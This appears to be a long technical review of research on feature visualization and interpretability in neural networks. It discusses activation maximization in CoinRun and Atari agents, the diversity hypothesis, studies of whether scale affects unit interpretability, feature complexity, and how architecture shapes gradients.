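|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Without the buzzsaw direction | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Without the direction for enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

Collisions with enemies moving right rose because enemies can change direction. The edits had the specific effects expected from the labels, which is strong evidence that the labels are right. However, the labels are incomplete. When the researchers left the network unedited and made the buzzsaws invisible, it hit a buzzsaw in 32.20% of levels, so it must have other ways of detecting them.

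The layer for which activation maximization produced clouds of colour also contained features that people could name and that affected play as expected. The method's failure therefore doesn't mean that the network had no recognisable features.

### Visual shortcuts

The CoinRun team suggest that the game requires little visual ability. It uses only a handful of graphics, so a network can recognise a coin from a small arrangement of pixels without representing its whole shape. This shortcut works on the narrow range of screens the game produces, but activation maximization searches all possible images, where the shortcut may respond to almost anything.

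Some of their observations fit this account. For one screen, just ten combinations of position and channel accounted for more than 80% of the total attribution, as one would expect if a few pixels determine the network's output. In another case, the value function jumped from 95% to 98% for one time step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background happened to be next to a wall and activated the coin feature.

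But the account doesn't fully explain the contrast with photographs. Nguyen and colleagues showed with their evolved patterns that ImageNet networks also respond strongly to meaningless images, yet simple constraints on the search are often enough to make visualizations of these networks readable. For the account to explain the contrast, the shortcuts in CoinRun would have to make this problem much worse than it is in ImageNet networks, and the team did not measure whether they do.

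The experiment with random graphics also fits the explanation poorly. More varied graphics should make it harder for the network to rely on a few memorised pixels, but the images didn't improve. The researchers reply that the network can solve even the modified game with simple shortcuts. This may be true, but without an independent way to tell how much visual ability a game requires, the same reply could explain any failed attempt to improve the images.

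### The diversity hypothesis

The CoinRun team noticed that the layer with the clearest features detects objects, whose arrangement the game randomises. The layers below it seemed to contain mostly memorised combinations of colours, and the game has few visual patterns. The layers above it contained mixtures of objects that were hard to decipher, and the game's rules are simple and fixed.

This led them to propose the diversity hypothesis, which holds that a network will usually develop interpretable features at a given level of abstraction if, and only if, its training data vary enough at that level. Colours, objects and rules, for example, would be different levels of abstraction.

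The "only if" half is the claim that interpretable features will not develop without diversity. It rests on two premises. The first is that a feature is interpretable only if it is general, so that it means the same thing in many situations. The second is that training does not favour general features when the network can do just as well by memorising its training data.

The first premise is open to doubt. A network that had memorised a level might use a particular crate in the background to track its progress. Such a feature would be useless in any other level, but a person could easily understand it. The second premise leaves out other pressures. For example, a small network may not have room to memorise everything, so it may need general features even when its data are narrow. The researchers also wonder whether very large networks might develop interpretable features without diverse data.

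The "if" half is the claim that diversity is enough to produce features people can understand. The researchers don't mean this strictly, because a feature also has to be relevant to the task. If the game drew random clouds behind every level, the network would have no use for a cloud detector. They claim that diversity is very often enough in practice, because a lack of it is usually what stops a network from generalising to new levels. This also depends on general features being understandable to people. The network might instead detect a pattern of pixels that works on every level but corresponds to nothing a person would notice.

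### From 100 levels to 100,000

To test the hypothesis, the team trained networks on fixed sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, with two networks for each size. Two of the researchers then judged eight features from each network. They checked whether a feature consistently focused on the same objects and whether its attribution made sense. For example, attribution to background objects counted against a feature because the background doesn't affect play.

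| Training levels | Success on unseen levels (two networks) | Features judged interpretable (lowest to highest of four ratings) | Average of the four ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62%, 64% | 4–53% | 20% |
| 300 | 67%, 68% | 6–23% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 75%, 73% | 10–21% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90%, 90% | 24–45% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 98%, 97% | 54–90% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99%, 99% | 75–90% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99%, 99% | 70–96% | 84% |

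All the networks completed more than 99% of the levels they had trained on, so the low scores on unseen levels show memorisation rather than poor play. One network trained on 100 levels had a value function that rose smoothly as the level went on, as if it had memorised how many steps were left.

The overall trend supports the hypothesis, but generalisation and interpretability did not rise at the same rate. Between 100 and 1,000 levels, success on unseen levels rose by about 11 points while the average rating fell slightly. Between 10,000 and 30,000 levels, success rose by little more than one point while the average rating rose by 17. The raters also sometimes disagreed widely. For one network trained on 100 levels, one rater judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other judged 8.75% interpretable.

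The raters did not know how many levels each network had trained on, but they could sometimes guess from the smoothness of the value function. They also stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear, which could have exaggerated it. The researchers call the results "primarily illustrative" and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

Under the rating criteria, a feature that accurately tracks a crate in the background would lose marks because a good player has no use for crates. The ratings therefore partly measure whether a network plays the way a person would, and a network that has memorised its levels is bound to do badly by that measure. The difference might have been smaller if raters had judged only whether each feature had a clear meaning.

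An attribution that makes sense can still be misleading. In the original levels, coins received positive attribution, as expected. Another group later moved the coin to random places and found that agents trained on the ordinary game usually ignored it and ran to the right-hand end of the level. The network from the 2020 study did the same. In the altered levels, the coin generally no longer received positive attribution, and in one example the value function rose far more when the right-hand wall came into view than it did for the coin.

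The altered levels came from a slightly different version of the game, which lacks the speed squares, so the screens were unfamiliar in other ways too. The agents still played competently, but they pursued something other than the coin. This is consistent with the diversity hypothesis, because the original game randomises almost everything about the layout except the coin's position, which is always at the end. When the second group placed the coin at random in some training levels, agents missed it less often.

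The raters in this experiment judged features from dataset examples and attribution, not from synthetic images. Activation maximization had failed on the main network, which had trained on an unlimited supply of levels. The experiment therefore suggests that diverse levels lead to features that people can recognise in real screens, but it is not evidence that they make synthetic images clearer.

The researchers suggest a refinement that would explain both results. The gradient that guides activation maximization has to pass back through every earlier layer. If h(x) stands for the activations of the early layers and the unit computes g(h(x)), the chain rule gives

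∂a/∂x = (∂h/∂x)ᵀ ∂g/∂h

The second factor may point towards more "coin", but the first, which depends on early layers trained on only a few visual patterns, converts this into pixel changes. A lack of pixel-level diversity could then spoil the images for every later layer. Dataset examples don't need this gradient, because the network only has to respond to existing screens. The refinement is plausible, but the team's attempts to add pixel-level diversity did not produce the predicted improvement.

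### A network that predicts rewards

GoogLeNet learned from labelled photographs and the CoinRun network learned by reinforcement learning, so they differ in training method as well as training data. A second CoinRun experiment helps to separate the effects of these two differences. Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, trained networks on about 900,000 recorded moves, each labelled with its true reward, which is 10 if the character reaches the coin and 0 otherwise. The networks learned to predict this reward from the screens before and after the move.

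The main network predicted rewards well on held-out moves, with an average squared error of 0.046, compared with 0.92 for always guessing the mean. Filan then searched for inputs with the highest predicted reward, using the Fourier method and random shifts of up to 8 pixels. The images showed irregular shapes, pink in the first screen and cyan in the second, with no recognisable coin or character. Their predicted rewards ranged from about 200 to 1,200, although the true maximum is 10.

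Filan also started the search from real screens in which the character reached the coin. A fuzzy patch appeared around the two and grew until random-looking pixels filled almost the whole image. When he moved the character and the coin to one side, the patch appeared there instead. These images show that the region around the character and the coin matters, but a viewer would need to watch the search unfold to learn even that.

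The network also predicted high rewards for images that nobody had optimised. It predicted an average reward of 9.9 for screens of random pixels, with the same image before and after the move, which is almost as much as for reaching the coin. A second network, trained for longer, predicted an average of 70.5. But when Filan made a realistic change, editing screens so that the character jumped up to a coin above it, the main network's average prediction fell from 9.7 to 0.15.

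These results are what we would expect if the networks relied on shortcuts, since they are accurate on ordinary screens and erratic elsewhere. Filan's networks were not trained by reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning can't be the only cause of unreadable images. They also had 96 to 384 channels per layer, while the 2020 network had 16 to 32, so a shortage of channels is probably not the cause.

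Filan draws a more pessimistic conclusion than the CoinRun team. He also could not accurately estimate the distance between the character and the coin from the networks' activations with a linear formula. He takes these failures as evidence against the view that networks represent the features a person would consider relevant. Both conclusions can be true, because a network that chooses actions may need object detectors that a network predicting a rare reward does not. But unreadable images alone don't show that a network lacks such detectors, since the 2020 network had them and its images were equally unreadable.

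Filan later added misleading images, labeled with their correct rewards, to the training data. After this, searches that started from real screens left yellow pixels where the coin had been and a bluish smudge that resembled the character. This was a small improvement, whereas the CoinRun team's brief attempt at similar training had no noticeable effect.

### Atari games

Researchers had already had mixed results with Atari games, whose simple graphics date from early home consoles. *An Atari Model Zoo* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) presents synthetic images made for two kinds of network, DQN and Rainbow. A DQN has one output per action, which estimates the reward that will follow. Rainbow is a more elaborate version that estimates the probability of different amounts of reward. Both take the last four screens as input, in greyscale at 84 × 84 pixels, and have the same three convolutional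 layers.

Such and colleagues used only small random shifts for most images, and for some they added a total variation penalty and a penalty that pushes unneeded pixels to zero. First-layer images for Seaquest, a submarine game, looked like edge detectors. Third-layer images showed objects and patterns that changed between screens, like the blinking of a submarine running out of oxygen. For Pong, third-layer images showed vertical lines and small blobs that resembled balls. For Freeway, a game about crossing a road, the image for one Rainbow unit in a later layer seemed to show the lanes.

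Real screens supported some of these interpretations. The synthetic image for one Rainbow unit in Seaquest had blinking objects, and the screen patches that activated the unit most showed the submarine blinking just before it exploded. Other images remained obscure until the researchers looked at such patches. They also found a submarine detector in another network, Ape-X, without activation maximization, by watching its activations during play and then checking the patches.

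The output layers of Rainbow and DQN differed more. A Rainbow output for Seaquest gave an image in which Such and colleagues recognised the submarine's position and the seabed, while DQN outputs gave nothing comparable. Both networks had learned the same game, so the training data can't easily explain the difference. However, the Rainbow image maximised the probability of a low reward, a different target from the estimate of reward that the DQN image maximised.

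Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) reported a more complete failure in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They tried to regularize activation maximization on a DQN with total variation, blurring, random shifts, rotations, scaling and cropping, but all of these gave images that looked nothing like the game. They concluded that the network's features are "not complex enough" to reconstruct a meaningful screen.

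The two studies conflict less than they seem. Rupprecht and colleagues appear to have targeted the network's outputs, and Such and colleagues also had no success with DQN outputs. The readable images came mostly from units inside the networks. Such and colleagues also adjusted the penalties by hand to improve image quality in the third layer, which makes their successes somewhat less impressive.

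The Atari results are hard to reconcile with the idea that more diverse levels give clearer synthetic images. Seaquest doesn't generate new levels the way CoinRun does, so its images should have been less clear, but activation maximization showed partly readable objects in Seaquest and nothing readable beyond the first layer in CoinRun. The comparison is loose because different teams judged the images and the networks differed in size and input.

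Rupprecht and colleagues solved the problem by training a generator on 10,000 screens from each game and searching over its codes. An ordinary generator tends to omit tiny objects, such as the ball in Pong, because they cover few pixels. The team therefore gave more weight to errors in the pixels that most affect the agent's output and penalised reconstructions that changed the output.

They tested the generator by letting the agent play from reconstructed screens instead of real ones. In Pong, the agent's average score was 14 with real screens, −8 with an ordinary generator and 14 with theirs. In Q*bert, their generator preserved much less of what the agent needs, and the score fell from 64 with real screens to 31 with reconstructed ones.

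The resulting images look like game screens and helped the researchers find faults. When they searched for Seaquest screens that favour a particular action, the results often showed a submarine with very little oxygen, whichever action they chose. Surfacing is the only sensible action then, so they suspected that the agent didn't recognise the danger. They then watched it play and found that it died mostly from suffocation.

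They also trained an agent to drive in a simulator where pedestrians crossed the road carefully. When they searched for situations with low expected reward, the images showed other cars and traffic lights but no imminent collisions with people. The agent ran people over when the researchers put it in a simulator with distracted pedestrians. In both cases, the images suggested a fault that the researchers could check by watching the agent.

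But the clarity of these images is weak evidence of what the agent learned. The supplement includes reasonable-looking screens for Montezuma's Revenge, a game the agent had failed to learn. The generator had learned what the game looks like, so it could draw a clear screen whatever the agent had learned. The better evidence is which screens the search selects, as with the oxygen meter.

### Later work on games and diversity

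Nobody appears to have used raters who could not guess the answer, either to repeat the experiment with different numbers of levels or to rate synthetic images. *Interpretability in Action* (2024), a study of an agent that plays Minecraft, says that interpretability techniques for vision often fail on agents trained by reinforcement learning, but it cites the 2020 CoinRun study for this, so it isn't a second result. *Saliency as causality*, an unfinished online draft, follows the same general strategy as Rupprecht and colleagues. It describes training a generative model to simulate the game, so that gradients can be used to study how an agent's internal activity leads to its behaviour.

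Trim and Grayston (2024) studied an agent trained on randomly generated mazes and identified features for walls and pathways. The agent also tended to move to the top right corner even when there was no goal there. The hypothesis predicts interpretable wall detectors because the walls differ from maze to maze. However, finding them in an agent trained on varied mazes doesn't show that they would be missing if the mazes were all alike, as the "only if" half of the hypothesis predicts.

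Outside games, *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) tests a similar idea about shortcuts. The researchers trained small language models while varying the number of examples (200 to 200,000), the vocabulary (50 to 10,000 words), the number of rules, and how reliably a word played the same role. They expected more diversity to make it harder to succeed by memorising words, and so to encourage the models to learn the underlying rules. They concluded that diversity does drive the emergence of symbolic mechanisms, which supports the premise that diverse data push networks towards general solutions. The study doesn't test whether people find those solutions easier to understand, because the researchers detected the mechanisms by intervening on the models' internal activity.

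## Larger networks and larger training sets

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, found that single units do not become easier to understand as networks or training sets grow. Larger image collections should help if varied training data push networks towards features that people can understand.

There are two reasons to expect larger networks and larger training sets to change the images made by activation maximization. Networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's, perhaps because they rely on features that people also use. A larger network also has more units, so it may not need one unit to respond to several unrelated things.

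### Nine networks

The smallest network in the study was GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the largest was ConvNeXt-B, a much newer convolutional network with 89 million. The nine networks allowed several comparisons:

| What differs | Networks |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | From GoogLeNet (6.8 million) to ConvNeXt-B (89 million) |
| Width or depth | GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, WideResNet-50, DenseNet-201 |
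| Basic building block | ViT-B (a transformer) and ConvNeXt-B |
| Training set | ResNet-50 and ViT-B, each in one version trained on about 1 million ImageNet photographs and another trained on 400 million captioned images |
| Adversarial robustness | ResNet-50, in an ordinary version and one trained to withstand small, deliberate changes to its input |

The versions trained on 400 million images come from CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions instead of sorting them into categories. The comparison of training sets therefore changes both the task and the amount of data.

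Online participants did the two-photograph choice task that Borowski and colleagues introduced, with either synthetic images or dataset examples as references. For the main test, the researchers picked 84 units per network by drawing a layer at random and then a unit within it, because drawing from all units at once would have favoured later layers, which usually have more units. Thirty people judged each unit with each kind of reference image.

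Across all its experiments, the study collected over 130,000 responses from more than 1,900 people about 767 units. Only 76,000 passed the quality checks, which excluded people who failed more than one of five obvious trials or finished in under 135 seconds. The researchers published the responses as a dataset, *ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which others can use to develop automatic measures.

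### Making the synthetic images comparable

Researchers had tuned the usual feature visualization method on GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues found that two of its settings did not transfer to other networks: the number of search steps and the weight of the diversity term, which pushes the images for a unit to differ from each other. The best values sometimes differed even between units in the same layer, so any fixed choice would have favoured some networks.

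They therefore let a program choose both settings for each unit. A search runs for at least 2,500 steps and ends when the gradient stops shrinking. The program sets the diversity weight as follows:

1. It records the highest activation that any photograph in the dataset produces in the unit.
2. It makes images without the diversity term and checks that they exceed this activation.
3. It tries a weight of 1 and multiplies it by 10 until the images no longer reach the activation of the best photograph.
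4. It searches between the last weight that worked and the one that failed, halving the range six times.

For example, if a weight of 10 works and 100 fails, the six halvings narrow the range from 90 to about 1.4. All the final images activate their unit at least as strongly as the best photograph does, and they are about as varied as that requirement allows.

This rules out the possibility that one network's images look clearer only because they activate their units less. But the researchers did not revisit every other choice in a method developed for GoogLeNet, so the synthetic images may still favour that network.

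Zimmermann and colleagues made no synthetic images for the two vision transformers, because the standard recipe gave incoherent pictures. Another group had published a method for transformers that seemed to give intelligible pictures, but one of its steps adds large amounts of noise to the image. Zimmermann and colleagues objected that this amounts to trying random images until some activate the unit. When they removed or reduced the noise, the pictures became unintelligible. The results for synthetic images therefore cover seven networks and exclude transformers, the architecture behind many recent large models.

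### No gain from scale

The paper shows the average for each network only in a chart. According to its text, scores with dataset examples were about 80% for all nine networks. Synthetic images gave lower scores in every network for which the researchers made them. A later paper charts the averages for synthetic images on an axis from 55% to 75%, which gives a rough idea of their range.

No network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. ConvNeXt-B and the transformers were harder to interpret, but most differences between networks were not statistically significant. With synthetic images, the robust ResNet-50 significantly outperformed every network except GoogLeNet. The project page for *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* describes GoogLeNet as more interpretable than the other eight networks, a stronger claim than the significance tests support.

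The study is good evidence against a large gain from scale, but it can't rule out a gain of two or three percentage points. Before it began, the researchers decided that a difference of ten points would matter in practice, and they chose the number of units to detect a difference of that size. In their pilot, scores varied between units with a standard deviation of 15 points. The average of 84 such scores has a standard error of 15/√84, or about 1.6 points, and the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 2.3 points. A difference would have to reach roughly 4.5 points to be statistically significant, and more after correcting for the 36 possible pairs of networks.

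The low score for the transformer trained on ImageNet is also less certain than it looks. In the control experiment by Colin and colleagues, a vision transformer overtook ResNet-50 once they accounted for answers reached by elimination. They tested only one such pair, but the result shows that the task can cause a difference of a few points between architectures.

Participants did worse with synthetic images from networks that were more accurate on ImageNet, where accuracy ranged from about 60% to 85%. Scores for dataset examples showed no such trend. The researchers found the same pattern when they replaced accuracy with a measure of how closely a network's decisions match people's. This result undermines one of their reasons for expecting scale to help.

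However, seven networks are a small sample for establishing a trend, and two of them, GoogLeNet and the robust ResNet-50, may account for much of the decline. They had the best synthetic images and were probably among the least accurate, since GoogLeNet's accuracy is only 69% and adversarial training usually lowers accuracy. GoogLeNet's score may be partly due to the recipe, and the robust ResNet-50's is due to its adversarial training.

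### Hundreds of times more images

Training on CLIP's 400 million images instead of ImageNet did not make units clearly easier to understand in either architecture. This comparison is the most relevant to the original question about data.

The test may have been unfair to the CLIP versions, because the photographs came from ImageNet for every network. ImageNet might contain few good examples for a unit that learned to respond to printed slogans, for instance. The unit's top photographs would then have little in common, even though the unit would be easy to understand from the captioned images it was trained on.

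The larger training set did seem to affect which layers people could understand. In both CLIP networks, scores with dataset examples were clearly higher in later layers than in earlier ones, and this pattern was much weaker in the versions trained on ImageNet. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that training on very large datasets may make later layers easier to understand and early ones harder. An average over the whole network would hide such a change. But the CLIP networks also learned from captions, which could equally explain why their later layers differ.

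More varied training data may help only up to a point, and ImageNet may already be varied enough that more photographs add little. Nguyen and colleagues got poorer images from networks trained on parts of ImageNet, and the CoinRun ratings plateaued after 30,000 levels. Both results fit this explanation, though the experiments measured different things.

### Slightly harder questions

The scores of around 80% come from the easiest version of the task, in which the strongly activating photograph is normally among the top 200 for its unit, out of about 1.3 million. In another experiment with ResNet-50 and its CLIP version, the researchers took the two photographs from less extreme parts of the unit's range. Even at the 99th percentile, about 13,000 photographs activate the unit more strongly than the one shown.

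This change alone brought accuracy with synthetic images close to the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy with dataset examples also fell sharply, and it fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. Units that people understood well in the easy task were not reliably easy to understand in the harder one.

The reference images and the new photographs may have come from separate groups. For example, a unit might respond very strongly to dogs and moderately to cars, and then pictures of dogs would not help with a question about cars. The researchers checked a sample of GoogLeNet units and found that activations tapered off smoothly, without a separate peak at the top. This makes separate groups less likely, but a smooth curve can still contain a mixture of subjects.

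When participants saw dataset examples, their confident answers were right more often than their less confident ones for almost all the networks. This held for at most two networks when they saw synthetic images, so a synthetic image that seems clear to a viewer may be no more useful than one that doesn't.

### Scores for 835 networks

The 2023 study tested only a few dozen units per network because it relied on human trials. Testing every unit of GoogLeNet alone would have cost about $25,000. In 2024, Zimmermann and colleagues used their automatic score to rate more than 70 million units in 835 networks. They estimate that the same experiment with people would have cost over a billion dollars.

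The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.908, with GoogLeNet scoring highest. That range is only slightly more than the 0.10 difference that the earlier study treated as important.

Most of the variation between networks came from their worst units, since the top units scored about 0.95 in almost every network. In the networks with the widest spread, one group of units scored like those of other networks, and another scored only slightly above 0.5, the score expected from guessing. A network can therefore have a low average because of one group of unclear units, even if many of its other units are as clear as GoogLeNet's.

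More accurate networks tended to have lower scores, though there were many exceptions. The Pearson correlation between average score and ImageNet accuracy is −0.5 in the paper's text and −0.54 in its figure, so accuracy accounts for 25 to 29% of the variation between networks. The earlier study found no such trend for dataset examples across nine networks.

The paper also lists networks that no other network beats on both accuracy and score. Some of them are:

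| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 69.15% | 0.908 |
| ResNet-34 | 72.97% | 0.904 |
| ResNet-50, with group normalization | 81.22% | 0.901 |
| EVA-02, small version | 85.72% | 0.890 |
| CAFormer-B36, first trained on a larger dataset | 88.06% | 0.864 |

Two other entries in the original list, with scores of 0.985 and 0.39, fall outside the range the paper reports and are probably misprints.

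This ResNet-50 is 12 percentage points more accurate than GoogLeNet, and its score is only 0.007 lower. High accuracy evidently doesn't require obscure units, at least up to about 81%. Above that, the best available scores fall faster as accuracy increases.

The correlation also doesn't show that accuracy itself is the cause, because the most accurate networks tend to be newer and differ from older ones in architecture, training method and training data. Comparing certain pairs among the 835 networks would separate some of these influences. For instance, one version of ConvNeXt-B was trained on the standard ImageNet set alone, and another was first trained on a much larger version with about 22,000 categories. Comparing the scores within such pairs would show the effect of extra data with the architecture held fixed, but the paper reports only the overall relationship.

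### How far these scores apply to synthetic images

All the scores in the large comparison are for dataset examples, so they may not hold for activation maximization. The 2023 study found a moderate correlation in a few networks between a unit's scores with dataset examples and its scores with images made by activation maximization, but no general relationship.

When Zimmermann and colleagues applied the automatic score to synthetic images, the averages for different networks had a correlation of 0.95 with the human results. They did not score synthetic images for the 835 networks, probably because the images are slow to make. In the 2023 study, one batch took 2 to 90 minutes.

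According to the paper, all 835 networks had at least their final training on ImageNet, and the program tested them with ImageNet photographs. Neither study includes a network trained only on digits, CIFAR-10 or a video game. Both studies examine the effect of increasing training data beyond a million varied photographs, whereas the claim about simple data concerns the effect of reducing it. Even if images became less clear as training sets grew beyond that size, this would not imply that they keep getting clearer all the way down to MNIST.

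Low resolution is one way in which image data can be simple. The networks took inputs of different sizes, and the researchers found no relationship between input resolution and score. Resolution alone therefore seems to matter little, although the photographs showed the same subjects at every size, and none of the networks took images as small as those of digits.

### One network over 100 epochs

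Trained networks differ in many ways, so it is hard to isolate the cause of a difference by comparing them. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore also followed a single ResNet-50 as it learned from ImageNet, calculating the score after each of 100 epochs, or passes through the training set.

During the first epoch, the score rose to about 0.93, higher than that of any of the 835 finished networks, including GoogLeNet. The rise came mainly from the later layers, while the early layers did not improve at first. After that epoch, the score fell as accuracy increased.

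This result strengthens the case that interpretability tends to fall as accuracy rises, because the architecture and training set stay the same. But it comes from one network, and many things besides accuracy change during training.

The researchers offer a hypothesis to explain this. A new network can improve fastest by learning very simple detectors, such as ones for colours or basic shapes. Blue in an image, for example, makes a fish somewhat more likely. People find these detectors easy to understand. Later in training, more complex detectors replace them, and these are harder to understand.

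To illustrate this, the researchers looked at some of the units whose scores had fallen most. After the first epoch, the photographs that activated each unit most shared an obvious visual property. By the end of training, it was harder to see what the top photographs had in common. These examples fit the hypothesis, but when a unit's score falls sharply, its top photographs will almost by definition look less alike than before, whatever caused the fall.

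### When simple and complex features appear

The hypothesis is that networks learn simple features before complex ones, and that people find the complex ones harder to understand. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (Fel, Béthune and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence about the order of learning.

Researchers trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 90 epochs and then extracted 10,000 features from its last hidden layer, about five times as many as the layer has neurons. Each feature is a direction, or weighted combination of neurons. The researchers call a feature simple if the network's early layers already contain the information needed to calculate it.

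To measure this, they try to predict the feature's value z from the activations of each layer, using only a linear formula. Write H(z) for the uncertainty about z before seeing any activations, and H(z|fₗ) for the uncertainty that remains after the best linear prediction from layer l. The usable information in that layer is

Iₗ = H(z) − H(z|fₗ)

and the complexity of the feature is

K = 1 − (1/n) Σ Iₗ

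where n is the number of layers. The restriction to linear formulas matters. Encrypting a photograph destroys no information in the ordinary sense, since someone with the key can restore it, but it makes the contents useless to a simple decoder. This measure counts only what a simple decoder can use.

Suppose a network has four layers and the information is scaled so that 1 means a perfect prediction. A feature for blue sky might have values of 0.8, 0.9, 1 and 1 in successive layers, which gives K = 0.075. A feature for ears might have 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, which gives K = 0.65.

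The researchers grouped similar features and looked at examples. The simple groups included sky, sea, lines, blurred backgrounds and watermarks. Groups of medium complexity included parts of people and signs of low image quality. The most complex groups included ears, curves, whiskers and insect legs.

They then measured how early in training each of the final features became available. They used the same calculation, but predicted the feature from the last hidden layer at each epoch instead of from different layers of the finished network. A feature's complexity had a correlation of nearly 0.5 with the time it took to appear. Features that need more layers therefore tend to appear later, as the hypothesis predicts, although a correlation of 0.5 allows many exceptions.

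This analysis follows only features present at the end of training, so it would not detect a simple feature that the network learned early and then lost. The researchers also extracted a new set of features at every epoch. The average complexity of these sets rose rapidly and then levelled off.

### Does complexity make features harder to understand?

These results support the claim about the order of learning, but they fit less well with the idea that complex detectors replace simple ones. The finished network still relied heavily on features for colours and lines. Fel and colleagues estimated each feature's importance from its average contribution to the class scores. After the first epoch, importance had no clear relationship with complexity, but by the end of training the network depended mainly on simple features. The most important 1% of features became simpler during training, because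 the network learned to calculate them in earlier layers.

Average complexity levelled off after its early rise, but the interpretability score in the other experiment kept falling for the rest of training. The two networks followed different training schedules, so their curves can't be matched epoch by epoch. Still, if rising complexity alone had caused the decline, the score should have levelled off at around the same time as complexity.

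The weaker part of the hypothesis is its assumption that people find complex features harder to understand. Complexity here means how much calculation a network needs to compute a feature. Ears and insect legs are among the most complex features that Fel and colleagues found, yet they are easy to recognize. A feature for a particular kind of background blur is simple for the network to compute, but many viewers would struggle to say what it responds to.

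Scores from different layers also give reason to doubt that complex features are generally hard to understand. In the study of 835 networks, average scores fell over the first fifth of the layers, rose steadily through most of the rest and dropped again in the last tenth. A network can compute complex features in its later layers, so if such features were generally hard to understand, the scores should have fallen with depth.

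The score may also favour simple features, whether or not they are easier to understand, because the program measures how similar two photographs look. Two photographs with the same blue background look alike overall, but two that both show an insect's leg may have little else in common, so their similarity could be low even if a viewer could learn to look for the leg. Human participants can also judge by overall similarity, so the close agreement between the program and people doesn't remove this concern.

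Alternatively, units may begin to respond to more things at once as the network learns more features than it has units. Each feature could then remain easy to understand even as the units become harder to understand. The extracted features are directions rather than units, so measuring their complexity reveals little about how much each unit mixes features.

A direct test would measure both quantities in the same network. If the hypothesis is right, the units whose scores fall most should also be the ones whose complexity rises most. If mixing is the cause, scores should fall even for units whose separate features stay simple.

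### Clearer pictures, lower scores

The falling score seems to conflict with the earlier finding that synthetic images for class outputs become clearer during training. Early in training, for example, Punjabi and Katsaggelos's image for "tree frog" showed only green lines.

Both can be true because the studies measure different things. A viewer who knows that a unit responds to green can easily predict its response and will usually choose the right photograph. But activation maximization can show only a patch of green, which nobody would recognise as a frog. Later in training, the frog output may also depend on eyes and skin, which makes its image look more like a frog. Units inside the network, meanwhile, may respond to combinations that are harder to guess. Unlike these units, the class outputs have fixed meanings, so they can only become better detectors of the things they are named after.

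People who call an image clear may therefore mean that it shows a recognisable object or that it makes the unit's response easy to predict. Simple features tend to help with prediction but can make the image less recognisable. In both senses, clarity depends on what the network has learned from the data, and the size of the dataset is only one influence on that.

### Training for interpretability

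The same researchers have kept to their original conclusion in later statements. An undated page about the group's work, *Mechanistic Interpretability* from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, says that the interpretability of single units does not improve with scale in large vision models and may decrease. *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, by a separate group, gives some indirect support. Colin and colleagues did not find that capability and interpretability went together in their six vision transformers.

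The Max Planck group is adapting its automatic score for use during training, so that a network would learn both to classify photographs and to have understandable units. If such a network matched the accuracy of the best current ones with a much higher score, the negative correlation would reflect how people have trained networks so far, and higher accuracy would not have to mean a lower score. But a network trained this way could raise its score by devoting more units to colours and textures. In the 2024 paper, Zimmermann and colleagues warn that optimising the score could produce networks that score well but remain hard for people to understand. New human trials would be needed to check whether people understand the units better, preferably with the harder questions that brought accuracy with synthetic images close to guessing.

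## Convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers

The networks in the studies of scale also differed in architecture. Architecture affects activation maximization directly because the gradient passes back through every layer between the unit and the pixels, and each kind of layer changes it differently.

### Strides and pooling

Convolutional networks usually shrink their maps of activations from one stage to the next. A strided convolution does this by applying its weights only at every second position, for example. Take a row of pixels, numbered from 0, and a filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time. It covers pixels 0 to 2, then 2 to 4, then 4 to 6, so pixel 2 contributes to two outputs and pixel 3 to only one. If all the weights are 1 and every output has a gradient of 1, the pixels away from the edge have gradients of

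2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1

With a second layer of the same kind on top, the gradients become

3, 2, 3, 1, 3, 2, 3, 1

In two dimensions, this unevenness forms a grid or checkerboard pattern. Gradient ascent adds the pattern to the image at every step, whatever the unit detects. Weights of ½, 1 and ½ would cancel the effect, but ordinary training doesn't specifically favor those values. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each small block, also makes the gradient uneven. In a 2 × 2 block, one position receives the whole gradient and the other three receive none.

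Olah and colleagues show these patterns in *Feature Visualization*, though they say they don't fully understand why the noise forms. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), a study of image-generating diffusion models, describes a way to avoid some of them. Its search adjusts a compressed code instead of pixels, partly because the decoder that turns codes into pictures has convolutional blocks that would add their own checkerboards. However, codes outside the decoder's usual range gave oversaturated pictures, so the method needed extra penalties to keep codes within that range.

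VGG and GoogLeNet also rely on pooling, yet they are among the easiest networks to visualize. Strides and pooling help explain why activation maximization needs an image prior, but not why newer networks are harder to visualize.

### Skip connections

In a residual network such as ResNet50, each block adds its result to its input instead of replacing it:

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + Fₗ(hₗ)

Let Jₗ be the matrix of derivatives of Fₗ, and I the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged. For three blocks, the derivative of the final activations with respect to the first ones is

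(I + J₃)(I + J₂)(I + J₁) = I + J₁ + J₂ + J₃ + J₂J₁ + J₃J₁ + J₃J₂ + J₃J₂J₁

Each of the eight terms is a route for the gradient. One route passes through all three blocks, one bypasses them all, and the other six pass through one or two. Without skip connections, only J₃J₂J₁ would remain. ResNet50 has 16 blocks and therefore 2¹⁶, or 65,536, routes. DenseNet also has many short routes, because each layer passes its output to all later layers in the same group.

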